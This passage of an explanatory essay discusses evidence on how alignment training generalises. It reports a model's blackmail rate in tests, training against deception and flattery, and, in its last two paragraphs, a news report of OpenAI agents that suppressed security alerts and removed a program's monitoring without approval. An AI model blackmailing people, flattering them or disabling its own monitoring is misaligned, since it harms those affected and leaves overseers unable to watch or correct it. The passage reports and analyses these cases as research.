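Training on cases like the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the tests but did not improve the results of separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best in a broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) together with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

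These results suggest that reasons help a model extend good behaviour to new situations. However, the reasons were explanations written for the user, so the experiments don't show that the model represented the underlying ends and planned with them. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Even after training on documents, models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

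The wider evidence on generalisation is mixed. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers could already measure these problems, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model will treat a means that nobody thought to test.

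According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that one agent took an instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress security alerts, and that another removed a program's monitoring to make the program match a reference version. A single report like this can show that agents sometimes read routine instructions as permission to take steps nobody had approved, but not how often, because it doesn't count the agents that handled similar instructions correctly.

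It also cannot show why this happened. The agents may not have understood what the monitoring was for, or they may have understood and given it too little weight. Both considered whether to keep the safeguards, which suggests some understanding, but OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. Researchers could investigate by giving many agents the same task and varying only whether the instructions explain the purpose of the monitoring.
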